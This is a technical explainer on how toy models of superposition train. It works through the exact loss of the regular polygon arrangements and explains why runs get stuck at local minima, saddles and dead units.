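# Local minima, random seeds and phase transitions in training toy models of superposition

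## The toy model and the words needed to discuss its training

A toy model of superposition is a very small neural network that must reproduce its input after passing it through a bottleneck with fewer dimensions than the input has parts. The most closely studied version has a two-dimensional bottleneck, so everything the network has learned can be drawn on a flat page. Its good solutions are regular polygons. Training often stops at a polygon that isn't the best one, so researchers train the same network many times from different random starting points and keep the best result. Training also tends to progress in jumps separated by long flat stretches, and researchers use these jumps to test a mathematical theory of learning.

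The model comes from *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), by Elhage, Hume and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic. They wanted to explain why a single neuron in a trained network often responds to several unrelated things. They proposed superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by letting the directions that represent them overlap. This is hard to check in a large network because nobody has a list of its features. In the toy model, the experimenter defines the features and can see what the network does with each one. Elhage and colleagues expected superposition itself to occur in real networks too, but were much less sure about the geometry and the behaviour during training, which are what matter here.

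### The model

The input x is a list of c numbers between 0 and 1. Each coordinate is one feature. It equals zero with a fixed probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value spread evenly between 0 and 1. The network multiplies x by a matrix W with r rows and c columns, where r is smaller than c, and so obtains a hidden vector h = Wx with r coordinates. To get back to c numbers it multiplies h by the same matrix turned on its side, adds one bias per feature, and applies the ReLU, a function that keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero:

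output = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

The loss is the squared difference between output and input, summed over the features and averaged over inputs. Elhage and colleagues also let some features count more than others in that sum, but here they all count equally.

In this report, c is the number of features, r is the number of hidden dimensions, and n is the number of data points. The letters c and r follow *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023), by Chen, Lau and colleagues. The 2022 paper uses n for the number of features and m for the number of hidden dimensions.

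Column i of W, written Wᵢ, is the direction that represents feature i. When feature j is active, it adds its value times the dot product Wᵢ·Wⱼ to output i before the bias and the ReLU. This contribution is called the signal when i = j and interference otherwise. Interference between two features vanishes only when their columns are at right angles. Since the output depends on W only through these dot products, rotating all the columns together doesn't change it. Two runs that end in the same pentagon at different angles have therefore reached the same solution, so a solution is best identified by its arrangement, meaning the geometric pattern that the columns form.

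Without the ReLU, there would be little to study, because the best linear network of this shape stores r features' worth of information and drops the rest, much as principal component analysis does.

An autoencoder is any network trained to reproduce its own input. The toy model is one, but it is easily confused with the sparse autoencoder, a tool for interpreting language models that is meant to undo superposition. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) trained sparse autoencoders on 8 billion recorded activations from a layer of 512 neurons, to discover features that nobody knew beforehand. Their hidden layers had between 512 and 131,072 units, up to 256 times the width of the input, and a penalty term kept most of those units inactive on any given input. The toy model, which creates superposition, has a hidden layer narrower than its input. The experimenter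 knows its features from the start, and the sparsity is in the data.

The toy model is also useful for checking interpretability methods, because the right answer is known. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) presents a method for splitting a network's weights into separate mechanisms and tests it on the toy model, where it should return one mechanism per column of W.

### One input, worked by hand

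Suppose a model has four features, two hidden dimensions and zero biases, and the columns of W are at the corners of a square: W₁ = (1, 0), W₂ = (0, 1), W₃ = (−1, 0), W₄ = (0, −1). Suppose also that feature 1 is 0.8 and the others are zero.

1. The hidden vector is 0.8 times W₁, which is (0.8, 0).
2. Its dot products with the four columns are 0.8, 0, −0.8 and 0.
3. The ReLU turns the −0.8 into 0, and the output is (0.8, 0, 0, 0).

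This output matches the input exactly. The −0.8 was interference from feature 1 on feature 3, which points in the opposite direction, and the ReLU removed it, so it added nothing to the loss. A linear network with the same columns would have kept it, giving a squared error of 0.64.

Errors appear when opposite features are active together. If feature 1 is 0.8 and feature 3 is 0.5, the hidden vector is (0.3, 0), the output is (0.3, 0, 0, 0), and the squared error is 0.5. Neighbouring corners do not have this problem, because their columns are at right angles. A triangle fails in a similar way. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) finds that with three columns at 120 degrees to one another, the network recovers any single active feature exactly, but three equally active features cancel to a hidden vector of zero, which no decoder could tell from that of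 an empty input.

If five features are arranged as a regular pentagon, neighbouring columns are 72 degrees apart, so their dot product is positive and the ReLU lets the interference through. A negative bias removes some of this interference but also shrinks the signal, so the columns must be longer to compensate. Chen and colleagues calculate that the best compromise for a pentagon is columns of length 1.170 and biases of −0.282. With one feature fully on, each of its two neighbours then outputs 0.14 instead of 0, and the feature itself outputs 1.09 instead of 1. At half strength, the neighbours output 0, but the feature outputs 0.40 instead of 0.5. A pentagon therefore always reconstructs slightly wrongly, and we have to calculate whether it still has a lower loss than a square that ignores the fifth feature.

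### The one-active-feature limit

That arithmetic is much easier if no two features are ever active at once. Elhage and colleagues split the loss into terms by the number of active features, and found that the terms for inputs with one active feature or none come to dominate as sparsity rises. In one of their experiments, with five features that are each active 5 per cent of the time, about 90 per cent of the inputs with any active features have exactly one.

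Chen and colleagues work in the limit where exactly one feature is active in each input. To draw an input, they pick one of the c features at random, give it a random value between 0 and 1, and set the others to zero. In this limit, negative interference adds nothing to the loss, features at opposite corners of a square are never active together, and the loss has an exact formula. The limit leaves out every effect of features occurring together, so its results apply to very sparse data and need checking elsewhere. *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders* (Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner, 2026) proves general upper and lower bounds on the loss that become tight when data is very sparse.

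### Words for the training process

With two hidden dimensions and six features, the network has 12 weights and 6 biases. Any setting of those 18 numbers is a point in an 18-dimensional space, and the loss is the height above that point. Most terms used to discuss training describe this landscape, and a three-dimensional picture is enough to understand nearly all of them.

- **Gradient descent** changes the parameters by repeated small steps in the direction in which the loss falls fastest, like a walker in fog who feels only the slope underfoot. In *stochastic* gradient descent (SGD), each step estimates the slope from a small random batch of data, so the walker staggers a little.
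- The **seed** is the number that fixes a run's random starting weights and, in some experiments, its data. A new seed sets the walker down somewhere else in the hills.
- A **critical point** is a setting at which the gradient is zero: level ground.
- A **local minimum** is a critical point from which no small change lowers the loss. It is the floor of a hollow, and there may be a deeper hollow over the ridge.
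- A **saddle** is a critical point from which some small changes lower the loss and others raise it, like a mountain pass.
- A **plateau** is a nearly flat stretch in the graph of loss against training time. The walker is crossing ground that is almost level.

A plateau alone doesn't show whether a run is near a saddle or a local minimum. Near a saddle, progress slows until the run escapes along a downhill direction, and then the loss drops. At a local minimum, the loss can stay flat however long training continues. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) summarises research in which gradient descent, started from small weights, passes one saddle after another and produces a loss curve of long plateaus and sharp drops. Mathematicians have proved this for linear networks and some special two-layer ones. For deeper networks, a proof covering all of training was still an open problem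 when the paper appeared.

### Names for the polygons

Chen and colleagues found that many critical points of the two-dimensional model are regular polygons, and introduced a compact notation for them. A k-gon has k columns of equal length, spaced at equal angles, with equal biases. If k is smaller than c, the remaining features go unused. In the standard form, their columns have length zero and their biases are negative, so the network outputs zero for them for any input.

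Plus signs count the unused features that have a positive bias instead. The network cannot detect such a feature, but it can output a constant, and the constant that minimizes squared error is the feature's average value. In the one-active-feature limit, each of the c features is active with probability 1/c and averages one half when active, so the positive biases equal 1/(2c), or one twelfth for six features.

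Each minus sign stands for a corner of the polygon with a large negative bias, which keeps the corner's output at zero even when its feature is fully on. Chen and colleagues observed minus signs only on squares.

For six features, the labels read as follows.

| Label | Polygon | Unused features | Features reconstructed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4++- | square with one corner switched off | two, both with positive bias | 3 |
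| 4+ | square | two, one with positive bias | 4 |
| 5 | pentagon | one, with negative bias | 5 |
| 5+ | pentagon | one, with positive bias | 5 |
| 6 | hexagon | none | 6 |

Chen and colleagues list 18 such families for six features. A plot of a trained network may look less tidy than its label suggests, because when a negative bias holds an output at zero, the column for that output is only loosely constrained. The column can be short and point in an odd direction without changing the loss.

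### Three things called a phase transition

Physicists use the term "phase transition" for abrupt changes such as freezing. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) explains that a true phase transition exists only in the limit of a very large system, and that at finite size the change is smoothed out. Elhage and colleagues said they meant only a discontinuous change. Researchers writing about toy models use the term for three different events.

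In one sense, a phase transition is a switch in the best arrangement as the problem changes. Shi and colleagues give a simple example in which two features share one hidden dimension, and each is independently 1 with probability p and otherwise 0. Storing one feature and always answering 0 for the other gives an average loss of p. Storing both in opposite directions fails only when both are 1, and gives an average loss of 2p². The two losses are equal at p = ½, so the best arrangement switches there. Elhage and colleagues mapped such switches as they varied sparsity and importance, and Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, found one driven by the number of hidden dimensions. Each point on such a map is a separate problem with its own best solution.

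"Phase transition" can also mean a jump within a single training run, while the data distribution and the size of the network stay the same. Elhage and colleagues saw individual features move abruptly from one geometric role to another while the loss dropped, and compared this to jumps between energy levels. Chen and colleagues give a more exact definition of what they call a dynamical transition, in which a run is near one critical point at some time and near another at a later time, with no third critical point in between. This report calls it a *training transition*.

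The last belongs to Bayesian statistics, where nobody trains a network in the usual sense. A Bayesian learner starts with a prior probability for every setting of the parameters and reweights it by how well each setting accounts for n data points, which gives the posterior. With few data points, a large region of fairly good settings can hold more total probability than a small region of better ones. Each further data point multiplies the advantage of the better settings, and at some n most of the probability moves to them, for instance from the neighbourhood of the pentagon to that of the hexagon. This shift is a *posterior transition*, known in the literature as a Bayesian phase transition. The mathematics comes from singular learning theory, Sumio Watanabe's theory of Bayesian learning for models in which many parameter settings give the same function. Recent work such as *Susceptibilities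 for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) still describes learning as a selection between regions of parameters that shifts as the dataset grows.

The transitions discussed here are training transitions and posterior transitions, with the number of features, the number of hidden dimensions and the sparsity held fixed. Both can connect the same two polygons, but they are different kinds of event. A training run follows a path and can get stuck along it. The posterior at n = 700 does not depend on the path taken from n = 600, so a ridge between two polygons cannot stop it from shifting from one to the other.

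## Working out the loss of each polygon before training

Suppose a run with six features and two hidden dimensions levels off at a loss of 0.069. The loss curve alone does not show whether a lower loss is possible. For the toy model we can calculate this, because an exact formula gives the loss of any setting of the weights and biases in the one-active-feature limit. A pentagon with one feature left out has a loss of 0.0687 and a hexagon has a loss of 0.0482, so this run has stopped at a pentagon and a better arrangement exists.

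### The formula

Chen and colleagues derive the formula by averaging the squared error over every possible input. Let x be the value of the one active feature. When feature j is active, output i should be x if i = j and 0 otherwise. For each pair of active feature j and output i, the average squared error is an integral of a quadratic function of x.

When only feature j is active, with value x, output i is ReLU(dx + b), where d is the dot product of columns i and j, and b is the output's bias, which is negative here. If d is greater than −b, the output stays at zero until x reaches −b/d, then rises linearly to d + b at x = 1. The integral of its square is (d + b)³/(3d). If d is smaller than −b, as it is whenever d is negative, the output stays at zero and the pair adds nothing to the loss.

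The error in the active feature's own output takes a different form. If column i has length ℓ, the output is ReLU(ℓ²x + b). When x is below −b/ℓ², the output is zero and the error is x. When x is above −b/ℓ², the error is x − ℓ²x − b, which can have either sign. Integrating the squared error over both ranges gives a longer expression in ℓ and b.

Every term carries a factor of 1/3 from the integration and 1/c from the chance that a given feature is the active one. Chen and colleagues take both factors outside:

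L = H/(3c), where H = H₁ + H₂ + … + H_c

There is one Hᵢ for each output. If its bias is zero or negative,

Hᵢ = (1 − ℓ²)² − 3(1 − ℓ²)b + 3b² + b³/ℓ⁴ + b³/ℓ² + Σ (d + b)³/d

The sum runs over the other features whose dot product d with column i is positive and larger than −b. If ℓ² is smaller than −b or column i is zero, feature i cannot activate its own output even at full strength, and 1 replaces everything before the sum.

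If the bias b is positive, the terms before the sum are (1 − ℓ²)² − 3(1 − ℓ²)b + 3b². Each other feature then adds d² + 3db + 3b² if d ≥ −b, or −b³/d if d < −b.

H is easier to interpret than L. The average of x² is 1/3, so a feature whose output is always zero adds exactly 1 to H. A network that outputs zero for every input has H = c, and its loss is 1/3 for any number of features.

### The pentagon, step by step

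The best pentagon has columns of length 1.17046 and biases of −0.28230. Its H follows in five steps.

1. The squared length is 1.36998.
2. Neighbouring columns are 72 degrees apart, and the cosine of 72 degrees is 0.30902, so their dot product is 0.42335. The other two columns are 144 degrees away and have negative dot products, so they cost nothing.
3. For each neighbour, d + b is 0.14105, and (d + b)³/d is 0.00663. Two neighbours add 0.01326.
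4. The five terms before the sum are 0.13688, −0.31333, 0.23908, −0.01199 and −0.01642. They add up to 0.03422.
5. Each output therefore costs 0.04748, and the whole pentagon costs five times as much, 0.2374.

With five features, c = 5 and the loss is 0.2374/15 = 0.0158. With six features, the pentagon leaves one out. If that feature has a negative bias, it adds 1 to H, so the loss is 1.2374/18 = 0.0687.

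Only 28 per cent of the pentagon's cost is interference. The rest comes from features reconstructing themselves inaccurately.

### The levels for six features

The same arithmetic gives the loss of the other polygons. The table shows the six lowest levels in the catalogue for two hidden dimensions and six features.

| Arrangement | Cost of the polygon | Cost of unused features | H | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
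| 4 | 0 | 1 + 1 | 2 | 0.1111 |
| 4+ | 0 | 1 + 0.875 | 1.875 | 0.1042 |
| 4++ | 0 | 0.875 + 0.875 | 1.75 | 0.0972 |
| 5 | 0.2374 | 1 | 1.2374 | 0.0687 |
| 5+ | 0.2374 | 0.875 | 1.1124 | 0.0618 |
| 6 | 0.8675 | none | 0.8675 | 0.0482 |

The square reconstructs its four features perfectly, so its whole loss comes from the two features it leaves out. Moving to a pentagon stores a fifth feature, which removes 1 from the loss but adds 0.237 in distortion and interference. Moving from the pentagon to the hexagon removes another 1 and adds 0.630. The hexagon is the only arrangement in the table that stores every feature, and it has the lowest loss even though all six features are noticeably distorted.

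An unused feature whose positive bias equals its average value contributes 0.875 to H. Guo and colleagues give the loss for such a feature as its mean square minus the square of its mean. With six features, the mean square is 1/18 and the mean is 1/12, so the loss is 1/18 − 1/144. Multiplying by 3c = 18 gives 0.875. For any c, the contribution is 1 − 3/(4c).

How much a positive bias reduces the loss depends on how often features are active. If each feature is independently active with probability p, the same rule shows that a positive bias multiplies the loss from an unused feature by 1 − 3p/4. At p = 0.01 this is a reduction of less than 1 per cent, and the loss levels for 5 and 5+ almost coincide. They are clearly separate in the table only because every input there has one active feature, so p is one sixth.

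Each minus sign adds 1 to H and 0.0556 to the loss. For six features, a square with s plus signs and m minus signs therefore has H = 2 − s/8 + m. For example, the square labelled 4++- has H = 2.75 and a loss of 0.1528.

Losses can be compared with these levels only if they are on the same scale. Chen and colleagues add up the squared errors of all the features, while Guo and colleagues divide that sum by the number of features, as PyTorch's default mean-squared-error function also does. After this division, the hexagon's loss is 0.0080.

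The other is sampling error. For a pentagon with six features, most of the loss comes from the sixth of inputs whose active feature is unused, so an average over a small sample is noisy. Over 1,000 inputs, its standard error is about 0.005, while the gap between 5 and 5+ is only 0.007. Chen and colleagues recorded training and test loss, and also calculated the loss during training by putting the current weights into the exact formula. The formula's result has no sampling error from the test inputs, so it is the right number to compare with the table.

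### When another corner stops paying

Chen and colleagues give the same quantities for larger polygons, up to k = 8. The last column below is the difference between each polygon's H and the previous polygon's.

| Corners | Length | Bias | H of the polygon alone | Added by the last corner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | – |
| 5 | 1.170 | −0.282 | 0.237 | 0.237 |
| 6 | 1.321 | −0.618 | 0.867 | 0.630 |
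| 7 | 1.448 | −0.967 | 1.749 | 0.881 |
| 8 | 1.550 | −1.291 | 2.773 | 1.024 |

Each corner adds more loss than the one before, because the columns get closer together and need a stronger bias to keep them apart. Adding a corner lowers the total only if it adds less loss than leaving its feature out, which adds 1 − 3/(4c) with the best positive bias. With seven features, the heptagon's loss of 0.0833 is only slightly lower than the 0.0838 of a hexagon with one positive bias.

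With eight features, an octagon has a higher loss than a heptagon that ignores the eighth feature. The octagon's loss is 0.1155, while the heptagon's is 0.1145, or 0.1106 if the unused bias is positive. Someone who assumed that the best arrangement always has a corner for every feature would wrongly conclude that a run that settled at 0.1106 was stuck. Among the polygons in the table, the heptagon also has the lowest loss for every larger number of features.

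### What the catalogue covers

Chen and colleagues list 18 families for six features. Fifteen are squares with zero to two plus signs and zero to four minus signs, and the others are 5, 5+ and 6. Each family has a different loss, from 0.0482 for the hexagon to 0.3333 for a square with all four corners switched off and no positive biases, so the exact loss of a run that has settled at a catalogued point identifies its family. Some of these points are saddles, not local minima.

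To find the polygons, Chen and colleagues assumed that all columns have the same length and all biases the same value, then set the derivatives of H with respect to that length and that bias to zero. This gives two polynomial equations in two unknowns, which they solved numerically. The angles need no equation because, in a regular polygon, widening any one angle has the same first-order effect on H as widening any other, and these effects cancel since the angles must add up to 360 degrees.

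For k = 5, 6, 7 and 8, the regular k-gon is provably a critical point, both when the number of features c equals k and when there are extra features that go unused. The square needs separate treatment because the curvature of the loss there depends on the direction of approach, but the gradient of the loss is still well defined and equals zero.

The results for polygons with more than eight corners are numerical. Chen and colleagues checked polygons with 9 to 203 corners and found no solution when the number of corners was not a multiple of four. They conjecture that this also holds for larger polygons, and that a solution exists for every multiple of four. The equations for 12 corners have two solutions, and plots of the equations crossed, indicating a solution, for every multiple of four up to 204.

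The search covered only polygons in which every pair of columns less than 90 degrees apart interferes, and the conjecture holds only with that restriction. In a polygon with nine or more corners, a stronger negative bias can remove the interference between all but the nearest neighbours, and the formula then has other critical points. One such point is a regular nonagon with columns of length 1.62 and biases of −1.54. With nine features its loss is 0.1434, slightly worse than the 0.1388 of a heptagon that leaves two features out with negative biases.

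Labels that combine plus and minus signs also need care. When an unused feature has a positive bias, the gradient with respect to its column is proportional to the sum of all the other columns. That sum is zero in a regular polygon. In a square with one corner switched off, it is zero only if that corner's column still balances the rest, for example by keeping length 1 with a bias below −1. Chen and colleagues allow the column any length that keeps it switched off, so eight of their families include some points that have the right loss but are not critical points.

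Chen and colleagues do not claim to have found every critical point or to have proved that the hexagon is the global minimum for six features, so 0.0482 is only the lowest known loss. A run that settles above this value is certainly not at the global minimum, while a final loss clearly below it, measured with the exact formula, would mean the run had reached a new arrangement.

### When the loss can reach zero

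The hexagon's loss is well above zero, and further training would not remove it. For this kind of data, the conditions for zero loss are strict enough to check by hand.

For the loss to be zero, when feature i is active with value x, its output must equal x for every x between 0 and 1. A negative bias would make the output zero for small x, and a positive bias would keep it above zero as x approaches 0, so the bias must be 0 and the column must have length 1. With a bias of 0, the ReLU removes interference between two features only if the dot product of their columns is zero or negative. Zero loss therefore requires c columns of length 1, with every two at least 90 degrees apart.

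In a plane, at most four columns can meet this condition, and four can do so only as a square. *Regular two-distance sets* (Casazza, Tran and Tremain, 2019) proves by induction on the dimension that the limit in r dimensions is 2r. The proof removes one vector from a set with no positive dot products and projects the others onto the space perpendicular to it. The projection subtracts from each dot product the product of two numbers, each zero or negative, so no dot product can become positive. At most one projected vector can become zero, the one that pointed exactly opposite to the removed vector. Each extra dimension therefore makes room for at most two more vectors.

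Opposite pairs along perpendicular axes reach the limit. With one hidden dimension, this is the pair of opposite features that Shi and colleagues analyse. With two, it is the square, which Chen and colleagues confirm has zero loss for four features. Six features need a third hidden dimension to reach zero loss.

### Features that are always 1

The limit of 2r disappears if an active feature always has the value 1. The output then has to be right only when each feature is 0 or 1, so a longer column can compensate exactly for a strong negative bias.

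Consider a regular k-gon with columns of length ℓ and biases b, where exactly one feature is active and equals 1. Two conditions give zero loss:

- The active feature must output 1, so ℓ² + b = 1.
- Its nearest neighbours must output 0, so ℓ² cos(360°/k) + b ≤ 0. Columns further away have smaller dot products and are then silent too.

Substituting b = 1 − ℓ² into the second condition gives

ℓ² ≥ 1/(1 − cos(360°/k))

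Every regular polygon can meet this condition if its columns are long enough. The smallest squared length is 1 for the square and 1.447 for the pentagon. For the hexagon, the cosine between neighbouring columns is one half, so the smallest squared length is 2, which means a length of √2 and a bias of −1. An active feature then gives 2 − 1 = 1 at its own output and 1 − 1 = 0 at each neighbour. Longer columns can also give zero loss, for example with a squared length of 3 and a bias of −2, so the best hexagons form a continuous family.

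The required length grows quickly with the number of corners. A polygon with 100 corners needs a squared length of about 507 and a bias of about −506, so the correct output of 1 is a small difference between two large numbers, and computing it accurately takes high numerical precision. In *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023) trained the toy model on small, fixed sets of examples. With two hidden dimensions, the model arranged the examples, instead of the features, in a regular polygon. They note that with unlimited precision it can memorize any number of examples this way, provided the examples are perpendicular to one another and have length 1. Inputs with a single feature equal to 1 meet both requirements.

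The √2 hexagon also accounts for an apparent disagreement about the best solution for six features. In a write-up on the forum LessWrong, Neubauer and Assis took it as the optimal solution for very sparse data. They note in a footnote that it differs from the lowest-loss solution of Chen and colleagues, whose hexagon has length 1.321 and bias −0.618. They quote Zhongtian Chen's explanation that the classification left out the √2 hexagon because it lies on a boundary where the loss is not analytic, meaning that no single power series describes the loss on both sides.

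The hexagon lies on such a boundary, since its neighbours' outputs are about to switch on. But the two optima differ because of the training data, not the boundary. Neubauer and Assis trained on features that are either 0 or 1, while Chen and colleagues trained on features spread evenly between 0 and 1, and each hexagon has the lower loss on its own data.

| Hexagon | Loss when active features are spread over 0 to 1 | Loss when active features equal 1 |
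|---|---|---|
| Length 1.321, bias −0.618 | 0.0482 | 0.1446 |
| Length √2, bias −1 | 0.0833 | 0 |

The 0.0833 can be checked without the full formula. On evenly spread data, the √2 hexagon outputs 0 when x is below one half and 2x − 1 when it is above. The error is therefore x in the lower half and 1 − x in the upper half, and its square averages 1/12. The neighbours' outputs stay at zero, so they add no error. Conversely, when a feature equals 1, the hexagon of Chen and colleagues outputs 1.126 for that feature and 0.254 for each neighbour, and the squared errors add up to 0.1446.

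On evenly spread data, the √2 hexagon is not a critical point, because the gradient exists there despite the boundary and is not zero. Raising the biases slightly above −1 lowers the loss. The hexagon's loss of 0.0833 is also higher than the ordinary pentagon's. Someone who trained on evenly spread features and expected a loss of zero would call every run a failure, even one that had found the best known hexagon. If the features were all equal to 1, using 0.0482 as the target could lead them to accept a run that was still well short of the optimum.

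## Why a training run stops at a poor arrangement

A training run stops wherever the slope of the loss is zero, even if another arrangement has a lower loss. This can happen in several ways, one of which occurs in a model with only two weights.

### Two features on a line

Suppose the model has two features, one hidden dimension and biases fixed at zero. W then consists of two numbers, a for feature 1 and d for feature 2. Elhage and colleagues compared three ways of using the single dimension: store feature 1 alone, store feature 2 alone, or store both in opposite directions. In the limit where only one feature is active at a time, Chen and colleagues' formula shows where a run ends up from any starting point.

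If a and d have opposite signs, their product is negative and the ReLU removes all interference:

H = (1 − a²)² + (1 − d²)²

Each weight has its own term, and neither affects the other. The positive weight moves to 1, the negative one moves to −1, and the loss reaches zero.

If a and d have the same sign, each feature leaks into the other's output and adds a²d²:

H = (1 − a²)² + (1 − d²)² + 2a²d² = 1 + (1 − a² − d²)²

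The form on the right shows that H cannot fall below 1 while the signs match. H equals 1 and its gradient is zero everywhere on the arc a² + d² = 1. H depends only on a² + d², so a run moves straight towards or away from the origin and keeps the ratio of a to d. A run that starts at a = 0.4 and d = 0.3 ends at a = 0.8 and d = 0.6. If feature 1 then has the value x, the outputs are 0.64x and 0.48x, when they should be x and 0. The loss is H/6, or 0.167.

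With positive inputs and weights of the same sign, the ReLU never receives a negative number, so the network does no better than a linear one.

More training doesn't help either. The slope of H with respect to a is −4a(1 − a² − d²), which has a as a factor, and the slope with respect to d has the same form. A small step therefore multiplies each weight by a positive number and cannot change its sign. This is also true of the gradient from any single example, so the noise of small batches cannot change the signs either. If each weight is equally likely to start positive or negative, half of all runs start with matching signs and fail.

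### Letting the biases move

In practice the biases are trained too, which changes the result. Chen and colleagues do not treat this case, so the following derivation from their formula is new.

When a run is stuck on the arc with a > d > 0 and the biases are zero, the slope of H is 3d(a − d) in the bias of feature 1 and −3a(a − d) in the bias of feature 2. For a = 0.8 and d = 0.6, these slopes are 0.36 and −0.48. Descent goes against the slope, so if the biases are free to move, the bias of feature 1 falls and the bias of feature 2 rises. Feature 2 has the smaller weight, so its output is too low on average, and a positive bias makes up some of the difference.

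Because of that positive bias, output 2 is now above zero even when feature 1 is the active one, and a negative d would cancel the excess. The slope of H with respect to d gains a term 3ab, where b is the bias of feature 2. This term doesn't vanish as d approaches zero, because d is not a factor in it, so it pushes d down through zero to negative values. a and d then have opposite signs, d continues to −1, the biases return to zero, and the loss falls to zero. Evaluating the gradient at points along this route from a = 0.8 and d = 0.6 shows no place where the run would stop.

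A run stops moving if *a* exactly equals *d*, because both bias slopes are also zero there. But any slight difference between the weights grows, so this point is a saddle and real runs rarely stop there.

A more serious exception is a run whose second bias starts well below zero. Suppose a = 1, d = 0.2 and the second bias is −0.5. Output 2 receives at most 0.2 from feature 1 and 0.04 from its own feature, so it is always zero and its bias never rises. Training shrinks d towards zero to reduce the leak from feature 2 into output 1, and the network never learns feature 2.

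Elhage and colleagues trained their biases. For this two-feature problem, they trained ten models at each setting and discarded only the worst one before averaging. Dropping one model would have helped little if half of the runs had been stuck, so their choice fits the idea that trainable biases keep many runs from getting stuck.

### Why a pentagon holds a run

With six features and two hidden dimensions, the hexagon has the lowest known loss, yet runs settle at the pentagon. Chen and colleagues prove a result that explains this. Near a pentagon that leaves one feature out, with a negative bias on that feature, H splits into two parts:

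H = (H of a five-feature model) + 1

The first part depends only on the five columns and biases of the pentagon. The 1 is the loss from the sixth feature, and it is constant throughout the neighbourhood.

They then look at the curvature of the five-feature part. At the best pentagon, the loss curves upwards in every direction except rotation, which never changes the loss. Near this point, the loss can be written in suitable coordinates as a constant plus a sum of squares with positive coefficients, so no small change can lower it. The full model has 18 parameters, which give 14 independent directions that raise the loss and four that leave it unchanged. One of these four rotates the whole pentagon, and the other three move the sixth column and its bias. The pentagon is therefore a local minimum. The same argument covers the hexagon, heptagon and octagon whenever there are more features than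 corners.

The sixth feature is responsible for most of the error, but the inputs where it is active contribute nothing to the gradient. The sixth column is short, so the hidden vector for these inputs is close to zero. The five corners have biases of −0.282, which keep their outputs at zero, and the sixth output also has a negative bias. Every output is therefore zero and stays zero after any small change in the parameters, so the error doesn't change either.

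The flat region is fairly wide. If the sixth column points straight at a corner, that corner's output stays at zero until the column's length reaches 0.24. If it points midway between two corners, the limit is 0.30. An informal guide in the same paper gives a limit of 0.53, but the loss formula shows interference well below that length. The sixth bias can be any negative number low enough to keep the sixth output at zero.

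The flat region ends where the sixth bias is zero. If the bias rises above zero, output 6 switches on for every input, and H falls, with an initial slope of −3, until the bias reaches one twelfth, which is the arrangement 5+. A pentagon whose sixth bias is −0.01 is therefore very close to the region where H falls, but H is flat at −0.01, so gradient descent never gets there.

5+ does not lead to the hexagon either. Chen and colleagues numerically computed the curvature of the loss at 5+ and found that the loss rises in all 17 directions other than rotation. A run that reaches 5+ has a lower loss than one at 5, but it cannot drift to a different arrangement without its loss rising.

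A run can get stuck at a square in the same way. Near a square that leaves out two features, both with negative biases, the paper's formula for H adds the loss of a four-feature model, the interference that those two features cause at the corners, and a constant 2. The first two terms are zero at the square and can't be negative, so H is at least 2 nearby and the square is also a local minimum.

The pentagon is a local minimum, but in the two-feature model with biases fixed at zero, the point a = 1, d = 0 is a saddle. Making d slightly positive raises H to 1 + d⁴, while making it slightly negative lowers H to (1 − d²)². A run with d = −0.001 therefore moves away from the saddle, but slowly, because the slope is proportional to d.

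Chen and colleagues never saw a run move from the pentagon to the hexagon, though they allow that it may happen with a low probability at each step. Enough noise from random batches could carry a run over a low barrier in the loss. But if the sixth output is zero for every training example, the gradient on its bias is exactly zero in every batch, so the noise doesn't move that bias.

### Dead units

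The sixth output of such a pentagon is a dead unit, meaning that the number entering its ReLU is below zero for every example. A small change in the weights or the bias leaves the output at zero, so no example contributes a gradient through it. The error can still be large, since the unit outputs 0 even when its feature is present, but the gradient depends on how the error changes, not on how large it is.

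A unit's bias affects only that unit's output, so once the unit is dead, its bias stays fixed unless another part of the training method, such as weight decay, changes it. The unit's column of W can still move, because the model uses W both to encode and to decode. When the dead unit's feature is active, its column may switch on other outputs that should be zero, and the gradient then shortens the column or turns it away from their columns. This movement stops once the overlap is gone, and by then the column is even less able to reactivate its own unit.

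Other columns can activate the unit by growing or turning towards its column. This doesn't help much, because the unit then responds to other features, for which the correct output is zero, so the gradient lowers its bias further. Only the unit's own feature can raise the bias, and only when the squared length of its column exceeds the size of the negative bias.

This makes the starting weights important. Two columns of length 0.1 have a dot product of at most 0.01, so with columns that short, a unit with a bias of −0.02 is dead from the first step. If the weights start small and the biases are spread around zero on a larger scale, almost half the units will start dead. Starting all the biases at zero should avoid this, because with small weights the slope of H in each bias is then close to −3, so every bias rises at first. Units can still die later.

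At each of a range of sparsities, Neubauer and Assis ran 200 seeds from a square with random noise added and 200 from the √2 hexagon. The runs from noisy squares often ended with one or more dead units, which seemed to be the main reason for their higher average loss. A unit that began with a short column and a large negative bias usually stayed dead. In one run at a sparsity of 0.671, such a unit kept its starting values throughout training, and the run ended as a triangle.

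The runs that started from the hexagon serve as a control. For sparsities of 0.964 and above, the best solutions are hexagons, but the noisy squares seldom became hexagons. The network can represent a hexagon, so the obstacle is getting there from the square. Each training step used all 1,024 examples, so there was no batch noise to help a run leave a poor arrangement. Neubauer also tried a few runs with a step size of 0.05, ten times that of the main experiment, and found that hexagons would have been more common at that size. Larger steps may carry a run across a narrow minimum or a low barrier in the loss, though a few runs are weak evidence for any particular explanation.

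The moves that Chen and colleagues observed during training also point to dead units. They report eight moves between arrangements for six features. Seven start at an arrangement with at least one plus sign, meaning an unused feature with a positive bias, and each removes exactly one plus sign. For example, 4+ becomes 5, and 4+- becomes 4. A unit with a positive bias has an output above zero for at least some inputs, so it still receives gradients and can take on a feature, unlike a unit with a large negative bias. In each of these seven moves, a live unused unit probably became a corner or took the place of a dead one.

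The exception is the move from 5 to 5+, where the sixth bias goes from negative to positive. By the argument above, this can happen only if the sixth unit was still responding to its own feature. The runs that made this move were probably near the pentagon's flat floor but not on it.

### Why two dimensions are harder than three

Elhage and colleagues warn that a two-dimensional hidden space is easy to draw but very hard to optimize, much harder than a three-dimensional one. To get clean results for five features in two dimensions, they had to fit each model several times and keep the solution with the lowest loss. They do not explain why two dimensions are harder. The reasons below are inferred from the geometry, and no experiment has yet distinguished between them.

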